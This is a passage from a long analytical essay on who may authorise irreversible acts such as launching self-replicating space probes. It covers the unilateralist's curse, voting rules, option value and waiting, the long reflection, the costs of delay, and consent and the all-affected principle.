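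The fears were apparently groundless. The biochemist who led the effort writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him as saying in 1977 that he did not know whether he would do the same again. This does not count for much against the moratorium, since nobody knew in 1974 whether the fears were justified, and seven months was a short time to wait to find out more.

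Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes. The scientists doing the research had raised the alarm, reached agreement before a settled opposition formed, and had little money at stake. He thought that arguments over embryo research or inherited genetic changes involved too much commercial interest and too many conflicts of deep belief. The optimists of 1974 also waited only a short time before getting most of what they wanted. A company with a working probe, investors and no date for a decision would have much less reason to be patient.

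### When one actor can block

The curse also works in reverse, when one actor, called a spoiler, can block what all the others want to do. If any of five actors can veto an act, the most pessimistic one decides, and an act worth +1 fails 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members can each veto a resolution. Some vetoes plainly serve the interests of the country casting them, but others may reflect an honest but unusually pessimistic estimate. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, makes the same point against people who cite the curse only when they want to stop something.

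The model gives these results for five actors with independent errors:

| Who decides | A bad act (V = −1) goes ahead | A good act (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest of the five | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five, unanimously | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring unanimity becomes unworkable in larger groups. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, an act worth +1 would practically never pass. An act worth +3 would still fail 23 per cent of the time, even though a single government would misjudge it only about once in 740 times. The principle of conformity therefore applies to pessimists too, and a government that is alone in opposing an act should consider what the other 192 may have noticed that it missed.

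Majority voting becomes riskier when votes are repeated, because people can reconsider a refusal but not a launch. Suppose five actors vote every year on whether to launch a probe worth −1, making independent errors each time. The chance that a majority mistakenly approves the launch is only 3 per cent in any one year, but the chance of at least one such mistake reaches a half over 22 years. In practice, people's opinions this year resemble last year's, so the risk would grow more slowly. Still, a rule that is neutral in a single vote favours action if the vote can be repeated and only a yes is final.

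### Do the premises hold?

The model assumes that the actors want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it, but often they want different things. The economist Martin Weitzman called geoengineering a "free driver" problem, because it is so cheap that one country in trouble could do it for everyone. His paper *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012) proposes a supermajority rule in response. The laboratory experiments reported in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Tavoni, 2020) support the free-driver worry. Players did more geoengineering than was best for the group, and letting them undo one another's efforts caused heavy losses.

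When actors have different interests, the result can look like the unilateralist's curse, but the cause and the remedies are different. A hot country and a cold one could agree on every fact about sulphate particles and still want different temperatures. Sharing information or discounting their own estimates would not help, and a vote would decide whose interests prevail rather than correct a mistake. For probes, differing interests probably strengthen the case against acting alone, since a company that expects to profit from a launch has a reason to go ahead even if it estimates the common good accurately. That argument is separate from the unilateralist's curse, which depends on well-meaning actors making errors.

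The model also assumes that the value of the act does not depend on who performs it, which is not true in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence, and finds that those most worried about catastrophe can have the strongest incentive to hurry if they think a rival would be less careful. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, although it comes from rivalry and can arise without random error in anyone's estimates. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in a similar position. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so he confided in colleagues and, by Bostrom and colleagues' account, this set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated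 the German threat. Asking people in this position to discount their own optimism would not help, because they are acting out of fear.

Errors are rarely independent either. People read the same papers and make the same mistakes, as the Australians did with rabbits. If all five actors made exactly the same error, they would behave like one actor and go wrong 16 per cent of the time, whether they voted or not. If half the variance of each actor's error is common to all of them, the chance that at least one goes ahead with an act worth −1 falls from 58 per cent to about 41, and the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3 per cent to about 11. Shared errors therefore weaken both the curse and the protection that voting offers, but voting remains much safer.

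The remaining premise is that actors follow their own estimates without thinking about the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that perfectly rational actors would not do this. Five scientists, for example, might each decide separately whether to publish a risky paper. Publication is initially as likely to be good as bad, and each scientist has a private impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. If everyone followed their impression, a scientist who favoured publishing could reason that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which would mean that all four thought publication would be bad. With four impressions against publishing and one in favour, the odds are 27 to 1 that publication would be bad, so she should stay silent too.

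But if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would publish, whatever they thought, so she could infer nothing from the others' silence and should go back to trusting her own impression. To avoid this circularity, each scientist with a good impression should publish only some of the time. By the essay's calculation, the probability should be about 15 per cent if there are fifteen scientists.

Fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful paper almost 99 per cent of the time. By the essay's formulas, fifteen rational ones would do so about 43 per cent of the time, and would fail to publish a good paper 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the same fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so scientists who can communicate do much better by voting than by each deciding alone, however rationally.

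Real people fall between the two. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces bids from a 1994 laboratory experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman. Where winning was bad news about an item's value, people bid 3.78 on average, when a rational bidder would have bid about 3.00. In the opposite case, where they should have worried about losing, they bid 0.74 when they should have bid about 1.00. Where neither problem arose, they bid almost exactly the right amount, so the errors came from ignoring what winning or losing would reveal. The LessWrong essay cites US government auctions in which firms bid quite rationally. Those firms may have learned from bidding often, but a decision such as launching the first self-replicating probe offers little chance to practice.

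### Mavericks and institutions

Many people now admire individuals who acted alone against their peers' opinion. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking was wrong. If he had decided by imagining a vote among those colleagues, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, admits that Galileo seems obliged to obey the Church under the principle of conformity, and calls this "embarrassing". Both versions concede that the principle might have done more harm than good if people had always followed it.

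Hornbein (2020) builds on this concession in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. He adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. In his view, people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of prison, and a principle of conformity would only add to it. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons, he thinks the dangers are well known, and people should argue from those rather than from a general suspicion of acting alone.

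Bostrom and colleagues reply that the successes may be easier to remember than the failures. They also suggest that the curse may have offset an excess of deference, in which case removing it would have made things worse. The 2013 paper adds that humanity may simply have been lucky. The many individual gambles on science might amount to one large bet on innovation, and the fact that it paid off is little evidence that it was wise.

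The luck argument is hard to test and could explain away almost any record. A better reply is that most of the mavericks do not fit the model, which assumes people who share a goal but disagree about the facts. Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals. Ellsberg's colleagues were judging a war that some of them had helped to run, and a vote that included the public might have supported him. Galileo and Semmelweis were spreading ideas, which other people could check and reject. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands more than they needed to. These cases do not justify a company that wants to launch a probe because it thinks everyone else is too timid. If the company is wrong, nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, and a mistake that left no survivors would never enter the historical record.

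Hornbein is right that a general habit of conformity would be harmful. It would also weaken the remedy for the curse, because a vote beats a single judgement only if the voters think for themselves. One commenter on his essay imagines a country in which 90 per cent of people take their opinions from the same guru, so that their majority is one opinion repeated. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues mean by deferring in action.

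Armstrong (2016) raises a more practical objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He accepts the argument but thinks institutions already handle most cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. An entrepreneur with an idea that nearly everyone thinks worthless should probably try it, because it will fail in the market if it is worthless. Even geoengineering would in practice go through long international negotiations.

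Armstrong makes exceptions for tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. Institutions learn from past problems, and in these cases they have had little chance to. Self-replicating probes fall under all three exceptions. No later testing would catch the mistake, and current space law lets one government approve the launch. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep the list of reserved matters short, but not to leave the probes off it.

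### Who should vote

Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should take part in a group decision. Their simplest proposal is a vote among those able to perform the act, who are at least fairly easy to identify. But if two of three such actors favour the act, while nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it, it would seem odd to count only the three. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote, since it would influence the others without giving up anything itself.

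Limiting the vote to those able to act also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a hundred companies consider building a probe whose true value is −1, and only those with a positive estimate build one. About sixteen will. If those sixteen then vote without revising their estimates, they will unanimously choose to launch. The eighty-four companies that thought the probe a bad idea have no vote because they didn't build one. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in general terms, and it seems serious enough to rule out the simplest version of their proposal for anything that takes years to build.

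The 2013 paper also raises a political concern that the principle helps powerful groups hold together. It gives the example of mafia bosses who keep their cartel going by each deferring to the rest. Similarly, an agreement among the few companies able to launch probes might reduce the number of rash launches while making the companies much harder for anyone else to resist.

So the electorate should include people who could not or would not build a probe, but not necessarily everyone. Outsiders sometimes lack the relevant knowledge, and sharing it with them is unsafe when it concerns a dangerous virus. This is less of a problem with a probe, because explaining one does not launch it. More importantly, adding voters soon stops helping. If half the variance of each person's error is common to all, a majority of five wrongly approves an act worth −1 about 11 per cent of the time, and a majority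 of eight billion still does so about 8 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining risk comes from mistakes that everyone shares, which more voters of the same kind cannot remove, though people with different training and sources of information might.

The curse therefore supports using a group procedure that is not biased towards its most optimistic or most pessimistic member. This need not be a vote of all humanity. A well-chosen panel of a few hundred people, a court or an assembly of states could also make the decision, as long as anyone who wanted to go ahead had to accept it.

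## Option value and the case for waiting

A group that avoids the unilateralist's curse can still launch a probe too early. Even if its members correctly judge that the odds favour a launch, they might do better to wait, because a launch cannot be undone and they may know more next year. Economists worked out this logic in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about forests and canyons.

Suppose an irreversible project has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −100. Going ahead now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average, so the project would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if people will find out next year which case holds, they can wait, then go ahead in the good case and drop the project in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 on average, so it is better unless the delay destroys more than two thirds of that value.

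The difference of 40 is the option value. People who act now give up this value, though they may not notice, because they accept an avoidable 40 per cent chance of losing 100.

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both published this result in 1974. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk, since someone who cares only about averages should still prefer 60 to 20.

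Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short general proof that option value is never negative. Society can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. The land's later benefit depends on an unknown, θ, which people will learn before they choose again. Let B(1, θ) be that benefit if they develop the land and B(0, θ) the benefit if they don't. People who leave the land alone and then use what they learn can expect E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}], the average of the best choices. People who leave it alone but ignore what they learn can expect only max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}, the best of the averages. By Jensen's inequality, the first is never smaller than the second. The gap between them is the option value, which in the example is 60 − 20. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply used the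 averages.

A positive option value does not prove that waiting is right. Suppose that starting the project now also brings a guaranteed benefit of 50 this year. Acting now is then worth 70 and waiting is still worth 60, so people should go ahead. The option value is still 40, because it measures what the information is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Someone still free to act now won't wait for next year's information, so it is worth nothing to them. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole, but that one bounds the other. A derivation in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) implies that option value is at least as large as the value of information and sometimes larger.

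Graham-Tomasi suggests treating the hidden cost as a tax on acting early, equal to the expected loss in cases where people would later reverse the decision if they could. In the example the tax is 40, so the project should start at once only if starting early brings more than 40 in extra benefits.

The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with a commitment to preserve a forest for ever. Waiting also preserves the forest, and people can later keep it if it turns out to be valuable or clear it if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore never worse than the commitment and is often better. A treaty that banned self-replicating probes for ever, with no way to amend it, would give up the chance of +100 to avoid the −100, which people could avoid just by waiting.

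### How much must people learn?

The OECD names three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that option value, like reversibility, is a matter of degree. If people in the example could undo a bad result at a loss of 30, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 30 = 48. Waiting would then be better only if the delay destroyed less than a fifth of the value.

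Research can justify delay without providing certainty, but it has to be accurate enough that its result could change the decision. If the year's research gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 40 instead of 60, which is still twice as much as acting now. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth no more than acting now, because the project would still be expected to break even after an unfavourable result.

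Economists have seldom measured option value, and the few estimates vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more came to over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the clean-up on average. There is no reliable rule of thumb, and nobody has measured option value for anything like a probe launch.

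Arrow and Fisher considered an all-or-nothing choice, which describes launching a self-replicating probe better than clearing a forest. One working probe could have much the same effect as a thousand, whereas people can clear a tenth of a forest. When an act comes in degrees, Arrow and Fisher's result needs extra assumptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had thought, though it can fail if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

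### When the argument fails

Waiting has no option value if people learn nothing from it. Haqq-Misra's claim that research cannot settle whether to message other civilisations would, if true, remove this reason for postponing messages, though other reasons might remain. The problem is harder when people can learn only by acting. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the usual result may not hold if some development is needed to produce the information. For example, people may not know whether a replicating machine stays true to its design over many generations until one has run that long. The sensible response is to find a smaller, reversible trial, such as a machine that can copy itself only with a part that people supply, but such a trial might leave out what people need to learn.

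Waiting can also be irreversible. One reason to delay cuts in greenhouse gases until climate science improves is that money spent on new power stations is hard to recover, but as the OECD points out, warming continues in the meantime and may be just as hard to reverse. Saphores and Carr model this conflict for a pollutant that builds up over time. In their model, there is no simple rule for whether to wait or act when uncertainty about how the pollutant will accumulate is small, but emissions should be cut immediately when that uncertainty is large enough. Greater uncertainty therefore does not always favour delay, and anyone who appeals to option value has to show that acting closes off more than waiting does.

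Finally, the opportunity may not last. Saphores and Carr cite an early study of a plan to develop a scenic canyon on the Snake River in the north-western United States. If the canyon's value as wilderness keeps rising relative to the value of developing it, the best time to develop is either now or never, because the plan gets worse each year. An opportunity can also disappear. If each year of waiting brings a 1 per cent chance that civilisation loses the ability to carry out the project in the example, waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if it will arrive within about 110 years. At 10 per cent a year, the limit is about ten years.

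### The long reflection

The long reflection applies this reasoning to the entire future of humanity. *What is existential security* describes Toby Ord's three-stage plan, in which the long reflection is the second stage. It begins once the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and will stay low, and it ends when humanity starts working to achieve its potential. Proposals for how long it should last range from centuries to a million years, according to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*.

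*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) excerpts two 2018 interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill described the idea. He imagines ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is valuable before anyone moves to the stars, and compares this with thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. The scale is roughly right, since if civilisation lasts a billion years, ten thousand years correspond to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

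MacAskill's main reason for waiting is that people in the past confidently made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle defended slavery, even though he was brilliant and took ethics seriously. People today probably hold some beliefs that their descendants will find just as shocking, so MacAskill wants to give great weight to "moral option value", the value of keeping choices open until people better understand what is right. *For A Deep Reflection* applies the point to space. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and settlers today might take factory farming.

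The essay adds that a small moral error could waste nearly everything. Suppose pleasure is what matters, but people fill the Galaxy with minds whose desires are satisfied and who feel very little pleasure. Almost all the possible value would be lost. This probably overstates the problem, since an unsure civilisation could divide its resources between several ideas of the good. MacAskill himself suggests that the reflection might end in such a compromise. But a compromise also takes time to work out, and whoever launched first would have little reason to offer one.

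It is easy to grant that these decisions are uncertain and irreversible, but much harder to show that people would learn by waiting, because there is no agreed test for whether a moral view is correct. Astronomers might find out in a year whether a nearby planet has life, but philosophers rarely settle a question to everyone's satisfaction in that time. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that careful thought improves decisions even if morality isn't objective, just as it would help someone make a beautiful garden. The essay also argues that anyone who thinks more reflection wouldn't help should want people to reflect less than they do now, since the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This shows that some extra reflection is probably worthwhile, but not that the ten-thousandth year would add much to the first hundred.

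A better objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that long chains of reasoning go wrong, in morality as elsewhere, unless people check them against experience. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, a hundred-step argument is sound throughout only 37 per cent of the time. The reader concludes that people should reflect while they expand. This seems right for most social questions, and much of what people learned about the wrongness of slavery came from hearing the enslaved. But it is poor advice for a launch to other stars that nobody can call back. Postponing the launch does not require people to stop experimenting, because a society could first try out many ways of living on Earth and around the Sun.

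AI might make the reflection more practical. *For A Deep Reflection* expects that AI-assisted thinking could at some point achieve more in a few years than humans would in a thousand. If so, the reflection might fit into a decade, and most objections based on its length would lose their force. In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill wanted AI systems to supply arguments while people kept the final judgement, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to tell the systems to work out what is right and then do it, even if there is a right answer. Doing so would also give up the option that the reflection was meant to protect.

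Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a different worry about the claim that people who put most moral weight on preventing suffering should still work to prevent extinction, because wiser descendants could decide later whether to settle space. Gloor replies that if wise and careful people are going to control the future, most of the worst outcomes are already unlikely. The danger comes mainly from futures in which such people never get control, and the option to decide later does no good in those futures.

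His point applies to any long delay, because the value of an option depends on who will use it. In the worked example, power may pass to people who do exactly the wrong thing, dropping the project if it is good and going ahead if it is bad. If the chance of that is above 40 per cent, waiting is worse than acting now. This is a reason to care about institutions during the delay, and perhaps to shorten it. It is a weak reason to launch immediately, because people who expect the wrong people to take power that soon should also doubt their own fitness to decide.

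MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as an intermediate stage from which society is heading for something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would look like. The long reflection is one version of it. He compares humanity to lost walkers who don't know the way home but can see that they should climb to higher ground. He suggests that societies have their own version of John Rawls's primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. Examples include scientific knowledge, material abundance, low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also includes keeping a wide range of futures possible.

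He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. He again argued against fixed ideals in an interview with Wiblin (2026), saying that locking in today's best guesses would also lock in errors nobody can yet see.

Viatopia is easier to defend than the long reflection because it doesn't require the world to stop. A society could grow richer, cure diseases and build on the Moon while postponing the few choices that would rule out others. But viatopia is also vaguer. MacAskill calls his list provisional, and its items can conflict, since he wants both to keep many futures possible and to have structures that nobody can easily overturn. The economist Robin Hanson and others make a similar objection to the long reflection, that making the world safe enough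 to reflect would already require irreversible decisions.

### The cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how much humanity loses by settling space later. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

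Bostrom argues that people who want as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential. If the future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million years, so Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

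On the same assumption, a reflection of ten thousand years would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future by one in 100,000. Waiting then seems to sacrifice very little, but only if the world is safe in the meantime. Suppose humanity runs a one-in-a-million risk of extinction every year until it settles other stars, and none afterwards. Ten thousand years of waiting would then add about one percentage point of risk, a thousand times the one-in-100,000 gain. This is why Ord puts safety before reflection. The main drawback of a very long wait is what could happen during it, and the unused stars matter much less.

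In the 2003 paper, Bostrom says that people who care only about those now alive should put more weight on speed, because fast technological progress might save people who would otherwise die of old age. Bostrom (2026) develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

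That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33 per cent. The model also assumes that people must choose between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets them wait while safety research continues, the best delay is usually a few years. It is longest when research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting gains little because people learn little in the meantime. He also considers tests that show how dangerous a system is. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Waiting for the tests has option value only if their results can change what people do.

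Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper, which is a very large omission for a decision that might end humanity. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. But the deaths that would occur during a delay are real, and a supporter of the long reflection who ignored them would be making an equally large omission. Bostrom also warns that a pause meant to be brief can become a permanent ban, and people would then lose the option they were trying to keep.

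Delaying some acts would harm people now alive far more than delaying others. If superintelligence is delayed, people could die who would have been saved by the new medicine it could bring. Delaying a probe to another star would harm hardly anyone now alive, unless stopping the probe required holding back AI as well. The same is true of delaying the creation of billions of digital minds, since minds that don't yet exist don't need a cure. Delaying heritable genome editing would fall in between, because some parents now alive want it to spare their children a disease. So the general claim that delay harms people is a weak objection to postponing a probe's launch, even if it is a strong objection to a long pause in medical research.

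### Who holds the option

Arrow, Fisher and Henry all analysed the choice of a single decision-maker. When several actors could launch a probe, the option to wait is worth less to each of them, because another may launch first. If a company cares only about its own profit, faces the odds in the worked example, and sees an 80 per cent chance that a rival will launch during the year and leave it with nothing, waiting is worth only 12. Launching now is worth 20, so it should launch. If its rivals reason the same way, they will all try to launch immediately, although each would have preferred an agreement to wait.

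Option value is therefore a good reason for an agreement that binds everyone able to launch, but it doesn't establish who should make that agreement. Ten companies could sign it among themselves, two governments that controlled all the launch sites could impose it on everyone else, and a world dictator could keep the option open more easily than either group.

Somebody also has to decide when the waiting ends. In principle, it should end when the harm from another year of delay would outweigh the value of what that year would teach, but people will value both differently. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do. An 85-year-old and a 20-year-old could agree on every probability and still want different dates, and no calculation of option value can settle whose preference should prevail.

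## Whether everyone affected must consent

When people who agree on the facts still disagree about a launch, someone's view has to prevail, and many people think it should not be the view of whoever owns the probe. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Launching the probe stakes something that belongs to everyone.
2. Nobody may stake what belongs to other people without their authority.
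3. So only everyone together may authorise the launch.

The first premise is clearest when the launch endangers people on Earth, since each person's life is their own. It is less clear when only distant stars are at stake. Nobody owns them, and a company that sends a probe to one takes nothing that anyone now has. It may deprive others of an opportunity, because later arrivals will find the star occupied. But it is disputed whether eight billion people can jointly own an opportunity that none of them can yet use.

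The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. If ten people each own a bicycle, nine of them cannot authorise the sale of the tenth person's. A majority can dispose only of what the group owns in common, such as a village pasture. Lives are more like bicycles than pastures, so the premises imply that each person has a veto when lives are at stake. A collective decision would need further justification.

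### Jonas and the wager in human action

The second premise is too strong as it stands. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, examined it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He treats every action as partly a wager, because nobody fully controls what follows from it, and asks what people may stake. He says that, strictly, they may stake only what is theirs, but that nobody could live this way. People's lives are so entangled that anyone who risks their own interests also risks someone else's, and doing nothing affects others too. So he permits ordinary risks to others, provided people don't take them thoughtlessly or for trivial ends.

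Jonas is much stricter about staking everything that other people have, including their lives. He would let a national leader risk the nation's existence in a war only to prevent a terrible future, not to win a magnificent one, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thinks most large technological gambles fail this test because they are meant to improve a situation that is already tolerable. A company that launched a probe for profit or glory would fail it too.

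The leader has two further excuses: as the nation's steward, he may presume that its people consent, and he knows that humanity will survive elsewhere if he loses. Someone who gambles with the whole species has neither excuse. Nobody can obtain future humanity's consent to its own extinction or dehumanisation, and Jonas thinks it would be almost mad to presume it. He concludes that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (English translation quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books), and that people should treat a serious and well-founded danger of this kind as certain, however good the odds.

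Jonas would disregard even future humanity's consent to its own extinction, because he thinks humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. He allows that one can speak of an individual's right to suicide, but not of humanity's. On this view, a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not authorise a launch that risked extinction. For acts of that kind, his argument supports a ban that binds humanity as well as companies and nations. It leaves humanity free to decide only about irreversible acts that put neither its existence nor its essence at risk.

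His rule is also a bad guide when every choice is dangerous. Suppose an asteroid has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the only way to deflect it has a 10 per cent chance of doing the same. Taken literally, the rule forbids the attempt, although refusing leaves humanity in far more danger. Jonas lets leaders gamble to prevent a great evil, and it seems reasonable to extend this exception to gambles with the survival of the species. The rule would then forbid increasing the risk of extinction to make things better, which would still rule out most reasons for launching a dangerous probe.

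### What could replace actual consent

Requiring everyone's agreement is even less workable among eight billion people than among 193 governments. If each person had only a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance of everyone accepting a launch would be about one in 3,000. The same requirement would also rule out driving, since anyone who drives past a school endangers children whose parents never agreed to the risk.

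One substitute is hypothetical consent, which makes a risk acceptable if the people exposed to it would agree to it once they understood it. This works fairly well for driving, because most people benefit from a rule that lets everyone drive carefully, and each person imposes about as much danger on others as they accept. A probe is different because its makers get most of the benefit while everyone may share the risk. Some people would refuse even if they fully understood the plan, because they would rather leave the Galaxy alone.

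Hypothetical consent also doesn't require asking anyone, so a company could decide on its own that humanity would approve of the launch. If twenty companies each made this judgement, the unilateralist's curse would apply again, this time to errors about what people would accept.

Another substitute is collective consent, where people accept a procedure and are then bound by its results. Voters who lose an election have consented to the winner in this sense. This consent is partly a fiction, since few people ever agreed to their country's constitution, but the losers do get an equal vote and another chance at the next election. They can campaign to repeal a tax, but an irreversible decision such as launching a probe gives them no second chance, so collective consent is a weaker justification for it than for an ordinary law. It is still much better than a board's guess about what people want,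 because people have to say so themselves.

### Giving a say to everyone affected

The all-affected principle, a common answer to the question of who should take part in a decision, holds that everyone affected should have a say. Fung and Gray, who introduce a Cambridge volume on the principle, contrast it with the usual assumption that democratic authority governs a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory. Under that assumption, people whose interests a foreign government profoundly affects have no democratic way to influence it. If the United States licensed a probe, about 96 per cent of humanity would be in this position.

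The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle extends much further than most people suppose. Who is affected by a vote depends on its outcome, which depends on who votes. People downstream of a proposed dam, for example, are unaffected if the country upstream votes against building it, but they still had an interest in the vote. To avoid this circularity, Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, counts everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. A parliament could in principle close its ports or start a war, so nearly everyone in the world qualifies for nearly every vote. Goodin accepts that, ideally, everyone would vote on everything in one global democracy. He concedes that this may be politically impossible and, given how little people sympathise with strangers, perhaps undesirable for now.

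Goodin thinks it does no harm to include people who have no interest in a decision, because they will vote at random and make no difference to the outcome. But random votes can outweigh the votes of a small community. If eight billion people each tossed a coin, one side would typically lead by about 70,000 votes. A town of 10,000 people who unanimously wanted to keep their library would then succeed only 54 per cent of the time. A principle that includes everyone also doesn't explain why a probe launch is special, since it gives humanity a vote on the library as well.

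But Goodin's reasoning also suggests that a list of reserved matters could weaken foreigners' claims to a vote in national elections. His electorate is so large because he allows for any possible agenda. A town council with legal power only over streets and libraries can do very little to people in Peru, so they hardly need a vote in its elections. If no nation had the power to license a self-replicating probe, people would have one less reason to demand a vote in other nations' elections, though trade and carbon emissions would still give them others.

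### A say in proportion to the stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would instead give people power over each decision in proportion to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects how well their life goes. Strong feelings alone don't create a stake, and financial interests are only part of it. People with no stake get no vote, so only the town decides about its library. Everyone gets an equal vote where stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in national elections. They think the principle supports subsidiarity, but also some kind of world government, because many issues now have worldwide consequences.

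Weighted votes can select the option that is best overall. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, person i gets |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))| votes. If everyone votes for their own interests, the votes for x equal the total gain of those who do better under x, and the votes for y equal the total loss of those who do worse under x. So x wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over all voters is larger than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)).

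If three people would each gain 1 unit from a launch and two would each lose 10, the launch passes by three to two when votes are equal, but fails by 20 to 3 when votes are weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose. A vote is still necessary because the organisers may know how much the decision matters to someone without knowing which side that person is on.

In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby defend a similar rule, in which a person's weight in one decision doesn't depend on how much power she has over other decisions. They contrast it with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. That proposal could work badly for deciding whether to launch a probe. People whose village floods every year might use most of their votes on flood defences, leaving the launch decision to people with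 fewer worries.

Under proportionality, a decision belongs to humanity as a whole if nearly everyone has a large stake of similar size in it. The American central bank's interest rate decisions don't qualify, because the bank can reverse a change within months, and the change matters far more to a homeowner in Ohio than to a farmer in Laos. A launch that might destroy the Earth does qualify, because it threatens both of their lives. Irreversibility increases their stakes further because it rules out later remedies.

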